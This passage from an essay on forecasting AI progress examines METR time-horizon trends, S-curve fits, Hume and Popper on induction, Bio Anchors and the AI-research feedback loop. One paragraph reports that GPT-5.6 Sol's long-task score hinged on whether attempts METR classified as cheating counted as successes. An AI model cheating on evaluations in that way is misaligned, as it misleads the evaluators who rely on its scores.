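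The comparison in the table also favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues chose its constants to minimise the error that the table reports, while METR minimised a different one. The last row shows how much this matters. A product of two exponentials can imitate METR's single exponential almost perfectly when γ₂ is close to zero, so it should do at least as well if both are fitted by the same criterion. Its error is instead more than eight times as large, because Ge and colleagues fitted the product models to successes and failures on individual tasks. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that all the errors are in-sample, meaning that they scored each curve on the same AI models they had used to fit it.

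### Stacked S-curves

The idea behind the second model is more durable than either fit. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version with any number of technologies, k, whose inflection points are evenly spaced at a distance α:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα)

Here x is time. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the growth rate of f is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. A single logistic curve σ grows at the rate 1 − σ, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the curve saturates. The growth rate of f at any moment is therefore roughly the number of technologies that have not yet saturated.

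With three technologies and inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12, the rates work out as follows.

| Time | First technology | Second technology | Third technology | Total growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The theorem puts bounds on the same pattern. Up to time zero, f grows like e^(kx), give or take a constant factor of at most five. Between the first and last inflection points it is approximately

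exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

which is a parabola on a logarithmic axis, rising ever more gently. After the last inflection point, f is stuck between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

On a logarithmic axis, a fixed stack of S-curves slows each time a technology saturates. The line stays straight only if a new technology starts growing for each one that stops. Ge and colleagues therefore read METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep arriving. They think this trend is sensible to extrapolate, since breakthroughs have been common for a decade, but see no guarantee that it will continue.

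Airspeed records show how a trend sustained by successive technologies can stop. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander divides the record's history into three or four generations of engine, beginning with propellers and then turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The record reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour in 1976 and has not been broken since. Alexander attributes this to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop the next engine. Physics did not prevent faster flight, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown more than twice as fast in 1967. A forecaster in 1976 who considered only whether faster flight was possible would have wrongly predicted that the record would keep rising.

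How worrying this is for AI depends on how many technologies contribute to progress. If two account for nearly all of it, the saturation of one could halve the growth rate, and recovery would depend on whether a third emerged. If progress comes from a hundred small improvements, losing one lowers the growth rate by about 1%, and replacements probably arrive often enough to keep the trend looking smooth. Ge and colleagues agree that base ability and reasoning could each be broken down further, into data, training algorithms, architecture and so on. They use only two categories because developers publish too little about their best models to support a finer split, but this may make the trend look more fragile than it is.

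The theorem is also hard to reconcile with progress since 2024. A logistic curve's growth rate always falls, so growth in a product of curves already under way can only slow down. Yet METR's doubling time became shorter. The fitted model can speed up because reasoning enters partway through as a new factor. That agrees with Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which attributes an acceleration on three of four measures to reasoning models. This finding supports treating reasoning as a separate technology, but it doesn't show when reasoning will saturate.

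### How the forecasts turned out

A model had already exceeded the ceiling of the single S-curve when Ge and colleagues published it in a preprint dated 9 February 2026. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December, with a horizon that Cotra gives as about five hours, or one and a half times the ceiling. The comparison is fair because METR measured the model before it expanded its task suite in January.

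Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 20 February with a horizon of about 12 hours, 3.6 times the ceiling. METR's move to a larger task suite affects this comparison, because it had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at a little over five hours, and Opus 4.6's horizon is 2.3 times that. The bottom of the estimate's 95% confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is only just above the adjusted ceiling. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the Opus 4.6 estimate by 40%, to roughly seven hours, which is still above the adjusted ceiling.

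By November the gap was too large for these adjustments to matter. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR measurements from a suite that included much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 12 times the original ceiling and nearly eight times the adjusted one.

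Ge and colleagues expected the product of two S-curves to stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then level off. The exponential, starting from GPT-5 and doubling every seven months, reaches a time horizon of about 6.7 hours on that date. Opus 4.6 had passed that level in February, so both projections were too low even for the period before they diverged.

AI has probably passed the forecast's ceiling too. The forecast put the reasoning curve at half its maximum on 6 June 2026 and the base curve close to saturation, so the total could only roughly double from about six hours. That suggests a ceiling of 12 hours or somewhat more, or about 19 after the adjustment for the new suite. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is twice the adjusted figure. This calculation is rough, but if progress had been about to plateau in the summer of 2026, the forecast should not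 have been that far off by the autumn.

Another problem is that the model puts the inflection point for base ability in late 2024, yet the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. An improvement in loss need not produce a proportional improvement in time horizon, but base models still seem to have had room to improve.

Stacked S-curves can be made to fit any result by adding another curve, so they cannot warn of a plateau, which was the reason for building the model. This remains a problem even if, as a defender could reply, some third technology arrived or developers found further gains in the first, as perhaps they did. Naam offers sceptics a more promising argument, which is that horizons on real research work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. However, that is an objection to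 the measure, and it does not make the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's own numbers any more accurate.

The paper later appeared at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The preprint's title had posed this as a question. The conference abstract repeats that the inflection point "has already passed" and adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts, but it mentions none of the AI systems that exceeded the S-curve's forecast. Ge and colleagues had written in the preprint that, as more data arrived, it would be critical to check which forecasting models had been more accurate. By that standard, METR's original exponential underestimated progress, and the S-curve underestimated it by much more.

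### How near a ceiling must be before the data show it

One failed S-curve forecast is weak evidence that growth has no ceiling. The data would look much the same whether the ceiling were ten times today's level or a thousand times, because a logistic curve is nearly exponential while it is far below its ceiling.

Write the curve as y = K/(1 + e^(−u)), where K is the ceiling and u = r(t − t₀) measures time from the inflection point. Long before the inflection point, e^(−u) is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is practically the exponential K·e^u. Dividing this exponential by the true value gives 1 + e^u, and since 1 − y/K equals 1/(1 + e^u), the ratio is

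1/(1 − y/K)

The gap between the exponential and the truth depends only on the fraction of the ceiling that the trend has reached.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential divided by true value |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 10 |

In the earlier example, the time horizon levels off at one working month, or 167 hours. If the best model is now at 40 hours, it has reached 24% of that ceiling, and a forecaster who had extended the exponential all along would have predicted 53 hours. No existing test can reliably tell a 40-hour horizon from a 53-hour one. If measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, the exponential forecast stays within the margin of error until the trend reaches half its ceiling. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours, five and a half times the central estimate. With an interval that wide, a single measurement could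 not rule out the exponential until the trend had reached 82% of its ceiling.

Scoring rules can add even more uncertainty than this. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts METR classified as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

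The systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered would not change the shape of the line if it moved every point equally. An error that affects new models more than old ones, however, can hide a flattening in the trend. METR suspects there is such an error, because noise in the task lengths probably inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable models, which are near the upper end of the suite's range. Correcting for it might lower those horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. By the formula above, a trend that is 30% of the way to its ceiling falls 30% short of the exponential. If the right correction is 30%, the inflation would cancel that shortfall exactly, and the chart would show a straight line.

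Having data from many models makes a bend easier to detect, because random errors partly average out. But a forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate can hide the start of a bend. The table assumes that the forecaster knows the original exponential perfectly, so in practice detection could come later than the table indicates.

On a logistic curve, growing from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes 3.2 of the original doubling times, and so does growing from 50% to 90%. Each stage lasts about 22 months if the doubling time is seven months, and less than a year if it is 3.6 months. A forecaster who is convinced of a slowdown only when progress falls to half the level predicted by the exponential trend would therefore recognize it just a year or two before growth had almost stopped. A trend that ends more abruptly than a logistic curve would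 give even less warning.

The same arithmetic makes it nearly impossible to estimate the ceiling from a slight bend in the curve. If the exponential exceeds the true value by 2%, the ceiling is 51 times the present level. At 5% it is 21 times, and at 10% it is 11 times. Data that are uncertain by 10% are compatible with all three, and with no ceiling at all. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its chart, since small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes". Its other reason, the lack of any sign of slowing, carries less weight, because a ceiling at four times the level of the newest models would leave hardly any evidence of slowing.

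The trend could also bend because of the tasks used to measure it, rather than because AI is nearing a ceiling. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from the data, requiring only that longer tasks never be easier on average. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

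The leading models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. If their underlying ability had improved at a constant rate, the horizon should have grown quickly during those two years and then more slowly, and a forecaster could easily have mistaken the slowdown for an approaching ceiling. Instead, the horizon kept doubling at least as fast after 2025, even though each doubling required a larger gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their result makes it harder to argue that progress was already flattening in 2025, but it also means that another easy or difficult stretch among the longest tasks could speed up or slow the horizon's growth without any change in the pace of underlying progress.

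Ge and colleagues take a similar view of the limits of curve fitting. To them, the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming, a question they say "can only be answered by domain knowledge".

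## The case for forecasting from causes instead of curves

Extending a straight line and fitting an S-curve both treat the shape of past data as a guide to the future. Other forecasters think forecasts should start from what causes the trend, because a trend doesn't continue on its own. AI has improved because companies bought chips, researchers found better methods and investors paid for both. On this view, whether AI keeps improving depends on whether companies, researchers and investors keep doing these things.

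### Laws and trends

In 1739, the Scottish philosopher David Hume accepted that people constantly draw conclusions about cases nobody has yet observed, but asked what justifies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that he considered two kinds of argument and found both inadequate. A demonstrative argument relies on logic alone, which can't rule out nature changing its course tomorrow because such a change involves no contradiction. A probable argument relies on experience, but experience is a guide to tomorrow only if the future resembles the past, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

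Bertrand Russell illustrated the problem in *On Induction*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, with a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. On the morning it was killed, the chicken had more evidence than ever that it would be fed. Russell also considers the reply that induction has a good record, since the future has so far always resembled the past. He answers that we have experience only of "past futures", and the question is whether future ones will resemble them. When joelbkr points out that extrapolating straight lines has so far predicted AI progress better than people's guesses, he is also relying on past futures.

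Hume's problem applies equally to both sides of the debate about AI. The prediction that developers will run short of electricity relies on induction, as does the belief that bread will be nourishing tomorrow. Russell's chapter is more helpful because it also shows how one induction can be better than another. Someone who expects the sun to rise can say that it always has, or can appeal to the laws of motion. We know those laws only from past experience too, but countless other observations support them, and we can also use them to work out what would prevent the sunrise. A collision with a large enough body could stop the Earth's rotation without breaking any law of motion. Similarly, the rule that unsupported bodies in air fall has exceptions, such as balloons, and the same laws explain both the rule and the exceptions.

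Karl Popper argued against forecasting from trends in *The Poverty of Historicism* (published as articles in the 1940s and as a book in 1957). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a statement about a trend, unlike a universal law, only records something that happened at a particular time and place. A trend can therefore stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Popper was criticizing the belief that history moves by necessity towards a fixed end, as in Marxism, but he named technical progress as one of the trends that had encouraged people to confuse trends with laws.

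Popper accepted that trends exist and could be used. In a passage that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints, he says that we can explain some trends, but that they last only as long as certain initial conditions, which may themselves be trends. His example is Marx's observation that societies accumulate more and more means of production, which we would hardly expect to continue in a country whose population was falling fast. Popper advises us to keep trying to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear. He thought that believers in historical destiny failed to do this, and called this failure a poverty of imagination.

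Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. The AI industry depends on capital markets, chip factories and governments, and its conditions have never repeated, so forecasters can't predict its progress the same way.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery would mean already having made it. Much of the progress in AI comes from methods that nobody has thought of yet, so a forecaster may be unable to say what next year's methods will be, but may still have a good idea of how much compute a year of new methods usually saves. Life insurers similarly estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. The rate of discovery is still only a trend, and it depends on how many people are looking and how hard the remaining problems are.

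### The Lucas critique and the charge of mysticism

The economist Robert Lucas made a related objection in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Governments were using statistical models of the economy to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that the models described how people had behaved under the old policy, and that people would behave differently under a new one. The standard example is the Phillips curve. British data going back to the nineteenth century showed wages rising faster when unemployment was low, and by the 1960s many economists thought a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But when inflation persisted, workers and employers came to expect it and negotiated wages accordingly. In the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

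The AI trend can change because people, including those who produce it, look at the charts and respond. Investors pay for data centres partly because they expect models to keep improving, so a year of disappointing models could cut the spending that later models need. Developers who know which tasks the best-known charts use can train for those tasks, and then scores on those charts rise faster than ability at other work. A government alarmed by the trend might restrict training.

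Lucas accepted that the models he was criticising forecast well over short periods, but he objected to relying on them after the rules had changed. A forecaster can therefore take his critique seriously and still extend the AI trend by a year if funding and regulation stay much as they are. The critique is a stronger objection to a ten-year extrapolation, because funding or regulation will almost certainly change substantially in that time.

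Yarrow Bouchard made a blunter version of this argument in May 2026 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Bouchard was commenting on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026), which argued that people who distrust speculation can no longer dismiss the idea of human-level AI within a few decades. It described the time horizon and the revenue of AI companies as clear empirical trends, and put the burden of proof on anyone who expects revenue growth to slow dramatically. Bouchard replied that extrapolating a trend without a causal explanation is "not empiricism! It is mysticism!" Extrapolating the speed of an accelerating car would predict that it eventually exceeds the speed of light, but nobody forecasts this because we know how cars work.

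Bouchard later quoted the physicist David Deutsch, who says that anyone predicting that a trend will continue should give a "hard-to-vary account" of its cause. An account is hard to vary if changing its details would stop it from explaining the facts. Stacked S-curves fail this test because a forecaster can always add another curve.

This is a sound argument against extending a trend forever, and the optimists in the same discussion agree. One of them, JoshYou, noted that Anthropic's revenue had tripled in a single quarter. Three more such quarters would have taken it to about $800 billion a year, and he said it would be stupid to project that. But he still expected growth to stay above 100% a year for some time, so he combined the curve with a judgement about how companies grow.

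"Mysticism" seems to me too strong a word for short forecasts, though. A passenger who knows nothing about engines can predict the car's speed one second from now quite well. Bouchard's other main example, that nobody can get rich by extending the graph of a share price, is a special case. Traders who spot a predictable rise buy the share at once, which removes the predictability, but trading can't remove a trend in time horizons in this way.

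### Why the line might be straight

Several explanations of the AI trend are available, and they imply different endings. To compare them, it helps to translate the time horizon into a failure rate. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model fails each step with probability q, and a single failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is

(1 − q)^n

which falls to one half when n is about 0.69/q. If the model fails 2% of steps, its horizon is about 34 steps, and if it fails 1%, the horizon is about 69. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* uses a model of this kind for METR's results. Real work is messier, because models can notice a mistake and correct it, but the simplification shows what needs explaining. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the failure rate per step must halve every seven months, and it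 isn't obvious why it should fall by the same proportion each time.

The most familiar explanation is that the inputs grow exponentially. If the failure rate follows a power law in compute or data, as loss does, exponential growth in those inputs cuts failures by a constant percentage each year. The trend would slow when the inputs slowed, and how much would depend on the equation linking compute growth to horizon growth. A shortage of money, chips, electricity or useful data could slow them. Data might run short in some fields but not others. Developers can keep generating practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer checks the answers, but they can't do the same for negotiating a contract or running a clinical trial.

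Another explanation doesn't require exponentially growing inputs. Developers look at what their latest model gets wrong and fix the most frequent failures first. Suppose there are many types of failure, ranked from most to least common, and each is 10% rarer than the one before. Fixing the seven most common types leaves 0.9^7, or 48%, of all failures, so the horizon slightly more than doubles. Fixing the next seven leaves 48% of the remainder, and the horizon doubles again. If new models come out at regular intervals and each fixes seven more types, the horizon grows exponentially with steady effort.

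The result depends on how quickly the failures get rarer. Suppose their frequency instead falls with the square of their rank, so that the tenth most common type is a hundredth as frequent as the first. Fixing the 20 most common types then leaves about half as many failures as fixing the ten most common, but halving the number again takes 20 more fixes, and halving it once more takes another 40. With steady effort, the horizon now grows linearly. The exponential trend would therefore end if developers reached a long tail of rare problems that have little in common.

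The trend would also end if each fix began to take longer. A failure that occurs once in a thousand hours of work takes many hours of work just to observe, and more to correct. But progress would speed up if one fix cured many types of failure at once, or if developers found a faster method of making fixes. Training on problems that a computer can grade may have been one such method, which would fit the faster growth since 2024.

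Targets can also keep a trend straight. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would require and by when. A company making circuit-printing machines therefore knew what its customers would need and what its competitors would offer. It had a reason to spend more if it fell behind, and if it got ahead it might have to wait for the makers of other equipment to catch up. Corrections in both directions would explain why progress was so regular, which a general desire for better chips does not.

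A target of this kind works only while companies believe that they can reach it and that customers will pay for the result. Physical limits can also put it out of reach, as chipmakers found when processor speeds stalled in the 2000s. AI has nothing as formal as the semiconductor roadmap. Developers do plan around one another's releases and the improvement that investors expect, but METR's chart is a record of what they have achieved, not a delivery schedule for suppliers. Targets are therefore the weakest of these explanations for AI. Lucas's objection also applies most strongly to them, because the trend would depend directly on people's belief in it.

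These mechanisms could all be at work. A long pause in the growth of compute would help separate them. If exponential inputs are the main cause, growth in the horizon should slow soon afterwards, but if developers are mostly working through a list of failures, it could continue for a while. No such pause has happened yet, so we can't tell from the past trend alone which mechanism matters most.

### Trends that outlive their causes

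Extrapolators usually reply that a list of known causes is nearly always incomplete. A forecaster can see the current method and its obstacles, but not the method that will replace it. Forecasts based only on known causes therefore tend to predict a slowdown, even in a field that usually finds replacements. The time trend includes the effect of past replacements, whether or not anyone can name them.

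For example, a forecaster who expected AI progress to slow because pretraining was becoming too expensive could have been right about the cost but wrong about the slowdown, because reasoning models arrived in 2024.

Extrapolators who make this reply often appeal to a deeper cause, such as the money and talent that go to anyone who finds a way forward. That may well be true, but it is a causal claim that holds only under certain conditions. Airspeed records, for example, stopped when nobody wanted to pay for the next engine. Incentives are also a vague cause, since they explain why people look for a replacement but not why they find one in time to keep the trend on its line. The reply works best where many groups are already trying different approaches and at least one shows early results, and less well where progress depends on a single resource with no substitute.

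### The biological-anchors forecast

Causal models can also fail in their own ways. The best-known example in AI is Bio Anchors, short for biological anchors, a forecast that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. She tried to estimate when it would become possible to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Alexander describes Cotra's method in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, had taken about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Cotra estimated how many operations a transformative model would need, using several biological comparisons, or anchors. One started from the computing power of a human brain. Another was all the computation in the brains of all animals over the course of evolution, about 10^45 operations. She took a weighted average of these anchors, forecast how quickly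 the available compute would grow, and worked out when it would reach the required level.

The growth forecast had three main parts: how much companies would spend, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how fast algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed for a given result. Multiplying them gives the growth of effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. Schubert gives the model's median date as around 2052.

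Cotra got a surprising amount right. Alexander credits her with roughly predicting the data centre boom, and growth in spending and in operations per dollar has been close to what she assumed. Her main mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress, which she assumed would make compute about 30% more productive each year. Estimates by Epoch AI, which John Crox used in a 2025 review of a later version of the model, put the figure at about 200%, a tripling every year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra expected.

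Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress came from a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019, the best method needed about 44 times less, a halving roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined test, but nobody could yet do that for transformative AI. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with much of the improvement already made, while the best language models still had plenty of room to improve.

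We can calculate how much each error mattered. Alexander says the model had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 12/log₁₀ G years if effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. Cotra's figures of 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute and 30% annual algorithmic progress imply that compute itself grew about 2.8-fold a year.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
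|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's original rates | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Algorithmic progress at the AlexNet rate | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithmic progress of 200% a year | 8.4 | 13 | 2033 |
| Both compute and algorithms corrected | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

These dates assume constant growth. Cotra's own date was later because she expected spending to grow more slowly after an initial surge. The comparison still shows that most of the error came from relying on a measurement of the wrong kind of task, and only a minority from her decision to reduce the AlexNet figure.

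The table also shows why the strange biological comparisons did so little harm. At Cotra's rate of growth, a tenfold error in the required compute moves the date by less than two years, while correcting algorithmic progress alone moves it by nine. Critics spent much of their effort on the anchors, the most eye-catching part of the report, although Cotra said she had done "very little research" on the parameter that mattered most. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed this, but only as an aside to a complaint about Moore's law.

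Nobody can say yet whether the date was wrong. A median of 2052 means that the model gave even odds of a later arrival, and it is only 2026. Alexander says that the date "no longer seems plausible", and puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022. When Crox put Epoch's figures into the later version of the model, it gave 2030, which Alexander says matches current opinion. But matching current opinion does not make a prediction successful, and some of that opinion comes from the same growth in compute that went into the calculation. So far, events have refuted the growth rate. They have also ruled out Cotra's lowest assumption about planning, that an AI model would need to work coherently for only a few seconds to transform the world, because models passed that point long ago without doing so.

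The forecast was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, blamed this on its use of single fixed values for variables such as algorithmic efficiency, instead of ranges that change over time. Growth compounds every year, so even modest uncertainty about its rate spreads the possible dates over decades.

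Bio Anchors also relied on extrapolation, since it replaced one unknown trend with trends in spending, prices and algorithms, and then extended those. Popper had allowed for this when he said that the conditions behind a trend may be trends themselves. Dividing a trend into its causes helps only if the forecaster knows more about the causes than about the trend, and in 2020 nobody knew much about algorithmic progress in language models.

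### When causes should outweigh the curve

Forecasts for the next year or two should rely mostly on the curve, provided funding, regulation and methods change no faster than usual. The curve includes the effects of causes that nobody has listed, which a causal model leaves out. A causal model that predicts a sharp break within that time should at least reproduce the growth of the past few years when given only the data available beforehand. If it would also have predicted a plateau in 2023, its prediction of one in 2027 deserves little attention.

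Forecasting from causes works better than extending the curve when a forecaster can name something the trend needs, measure how much of it is left, and show that it will run out before the forecast date. One necessary condition is enough without a full theory of AI progress, just as nobody needs a complete theory of ageing to see that child deaths can't fall below zero. It is hard to show that a condition is necessary, because developers will look for substitutes. A physical limit on the supply of chips is therefore better evidence that the trend will break than the exhaustion of one training method.

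Forecasters should also rely on causes instead of curves when the conditions behind a trend change. If a government capped the size of training runs, or investors withdrew, earlier data would be a poor guide to later progress. The same is true of changes that could speed progress up, such as AI beginning to do most of the research that improves AI.

Some questions can't be answered by extending a curve. In 2020 there was no chart of time horizons, so Cotra could not have used one. Even today, such a chart doesn't give a date for transformative AI unless someone decides how long a horizon is long enough. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously improving itself. That number comes from a theory about how research works, because it can't be derived from data on past models.

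## The case for expecting progress to speed up

Some forecasters think progress will outpace the current trend because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. AI systems are "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves", according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, the doubling time should keep shrinking. Extrapolating from past data could miss this, because people did nearly all the research for most of the period the data covers.

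### The feedback loop

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links. A more capable model, as measured by its ECI score, supplies more research labour. This labour adds to the total research effort, which also includes the compute used for experiments. More effort then leads to a model with a higher ECI score.

The loop speeds up only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Suppose each step up in ability multiplies research effort by k, and each step needs m times as much research as the one before. The time per step then changes by a factor of

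m/k

The steps get shorter if k is larger than m, and longer if k is smaller. In the table below, the first step takes 12 months and m is 1.5.

| Research effort after each step (k) | First step | Second step | Third step | Fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 times as much | 12 months | 15 months | 18.8 months | 23.4 months |

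In the top row, each step takes three quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many steps would fit into 48 months. A failed 1960 forecast that world population would reach infinity in 2026 used a similar, hyperbolic curve. In the middle row, AI contributes more and more to research, but progress stays on a straight line because the problems get harder at the same rate.

The value of k also rises as AI does more of the research. Suppose human researchers contribute 100 units of work. When AI adds only 5, doubling its contribution raises the total from 105 to 110, so k is barely above one. When AI adds 400, doubling its contribution raises the total from 500 to 900, so k is 1.8. The loop can therefore be too weak to notice for years and then become strong, which is why its proponents don't see a long record of steady growth as strong evidence against it.

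But extra labour may not add much if researchers have to wait for compute to run their experiments. If doubling the labour raises total effort by a factor of only 1.4, the second step takes almost 13 months instead of nine, and the loop slows down. Nobody knows k or m well enough to say which row of the table describes AI.

Even a loop that slows down can make progress faster for a while. If AI suddenly supplied ten times as much research labour, progress would speed up even if each later improvement took longer than the last. Davidson likewise says that automating AI research would make progress much faster even without continuing acceleration. On a chart of ECI scores, a one-time increase in pace looks like a steeper straight line, while a loop that kept accelerating progress would keep bending the line upwards. A single trend break is therefore weaker evidence for such a loop than it may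 seem.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in April 2026 using hindcasts, which are forecasts made with only the data available at a past date and then scored against what happened. It fitted eight curves to the early data, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, and measured how well each predicted later models. It then added the next data point, refitted the curves, and repeated the test. The main score was the average size of the errors over the following six months. This is a tougher test than the in-sample errors that Ge and colleagues reported, because a flexible curve can closely match the data used to fit it without predicting later data well.

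Epoch did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning programming problems. On the first three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

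On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best. Epoch suggests that progress was steady partly because developers haven't concentrated on training models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But Epoch had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

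The result is good evidence that progress sped up in programming and mathematics. It is much weaker evidence for a feedback loop, because the curve that predicted best is two straight lines with one break between them. Several curves that keep bending upwards predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a growth rate. The two-line model also benefited from hindsight, because Epoch chose its eight curves in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to split the data that way.

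The agreement between measures may also be weaker evidence than it appears. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models they measure, so the speed-up in both the ECI and time horizons could come from a shared measurement artefact. joelbkr pointed out a growing focus on easily graded tasks, which could raise both measures. Epoch acknowledges that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

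A more common explanation is that developers scaled up reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. They had been using far less compute for it than for pretraining, so they could increase that amount quickly until the two were about equal. After that, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total compute. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that, if the extra growth stopped soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

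The boost has turned out larger than that. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2023. Doubling every seven months would have raised this to about five hours by November 2026, but by then the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, more than a year and a half ahead of the old trend. However, the pace has hardly changed since growth sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, and the figure reported this November was 3.6. These figures show no sign of a second acceleration from AI speeding up research.

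### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal records on benchmarks, compute, hiring and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

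METR estimated that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, uses a recent slope of about 29 points a year for METR's graph, which implies roughly 15 points a year before October 2025.

The interval overstates the precision of the estimate. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of difficulty across the benchmark tasks, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger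 than it was.

METR therefore based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

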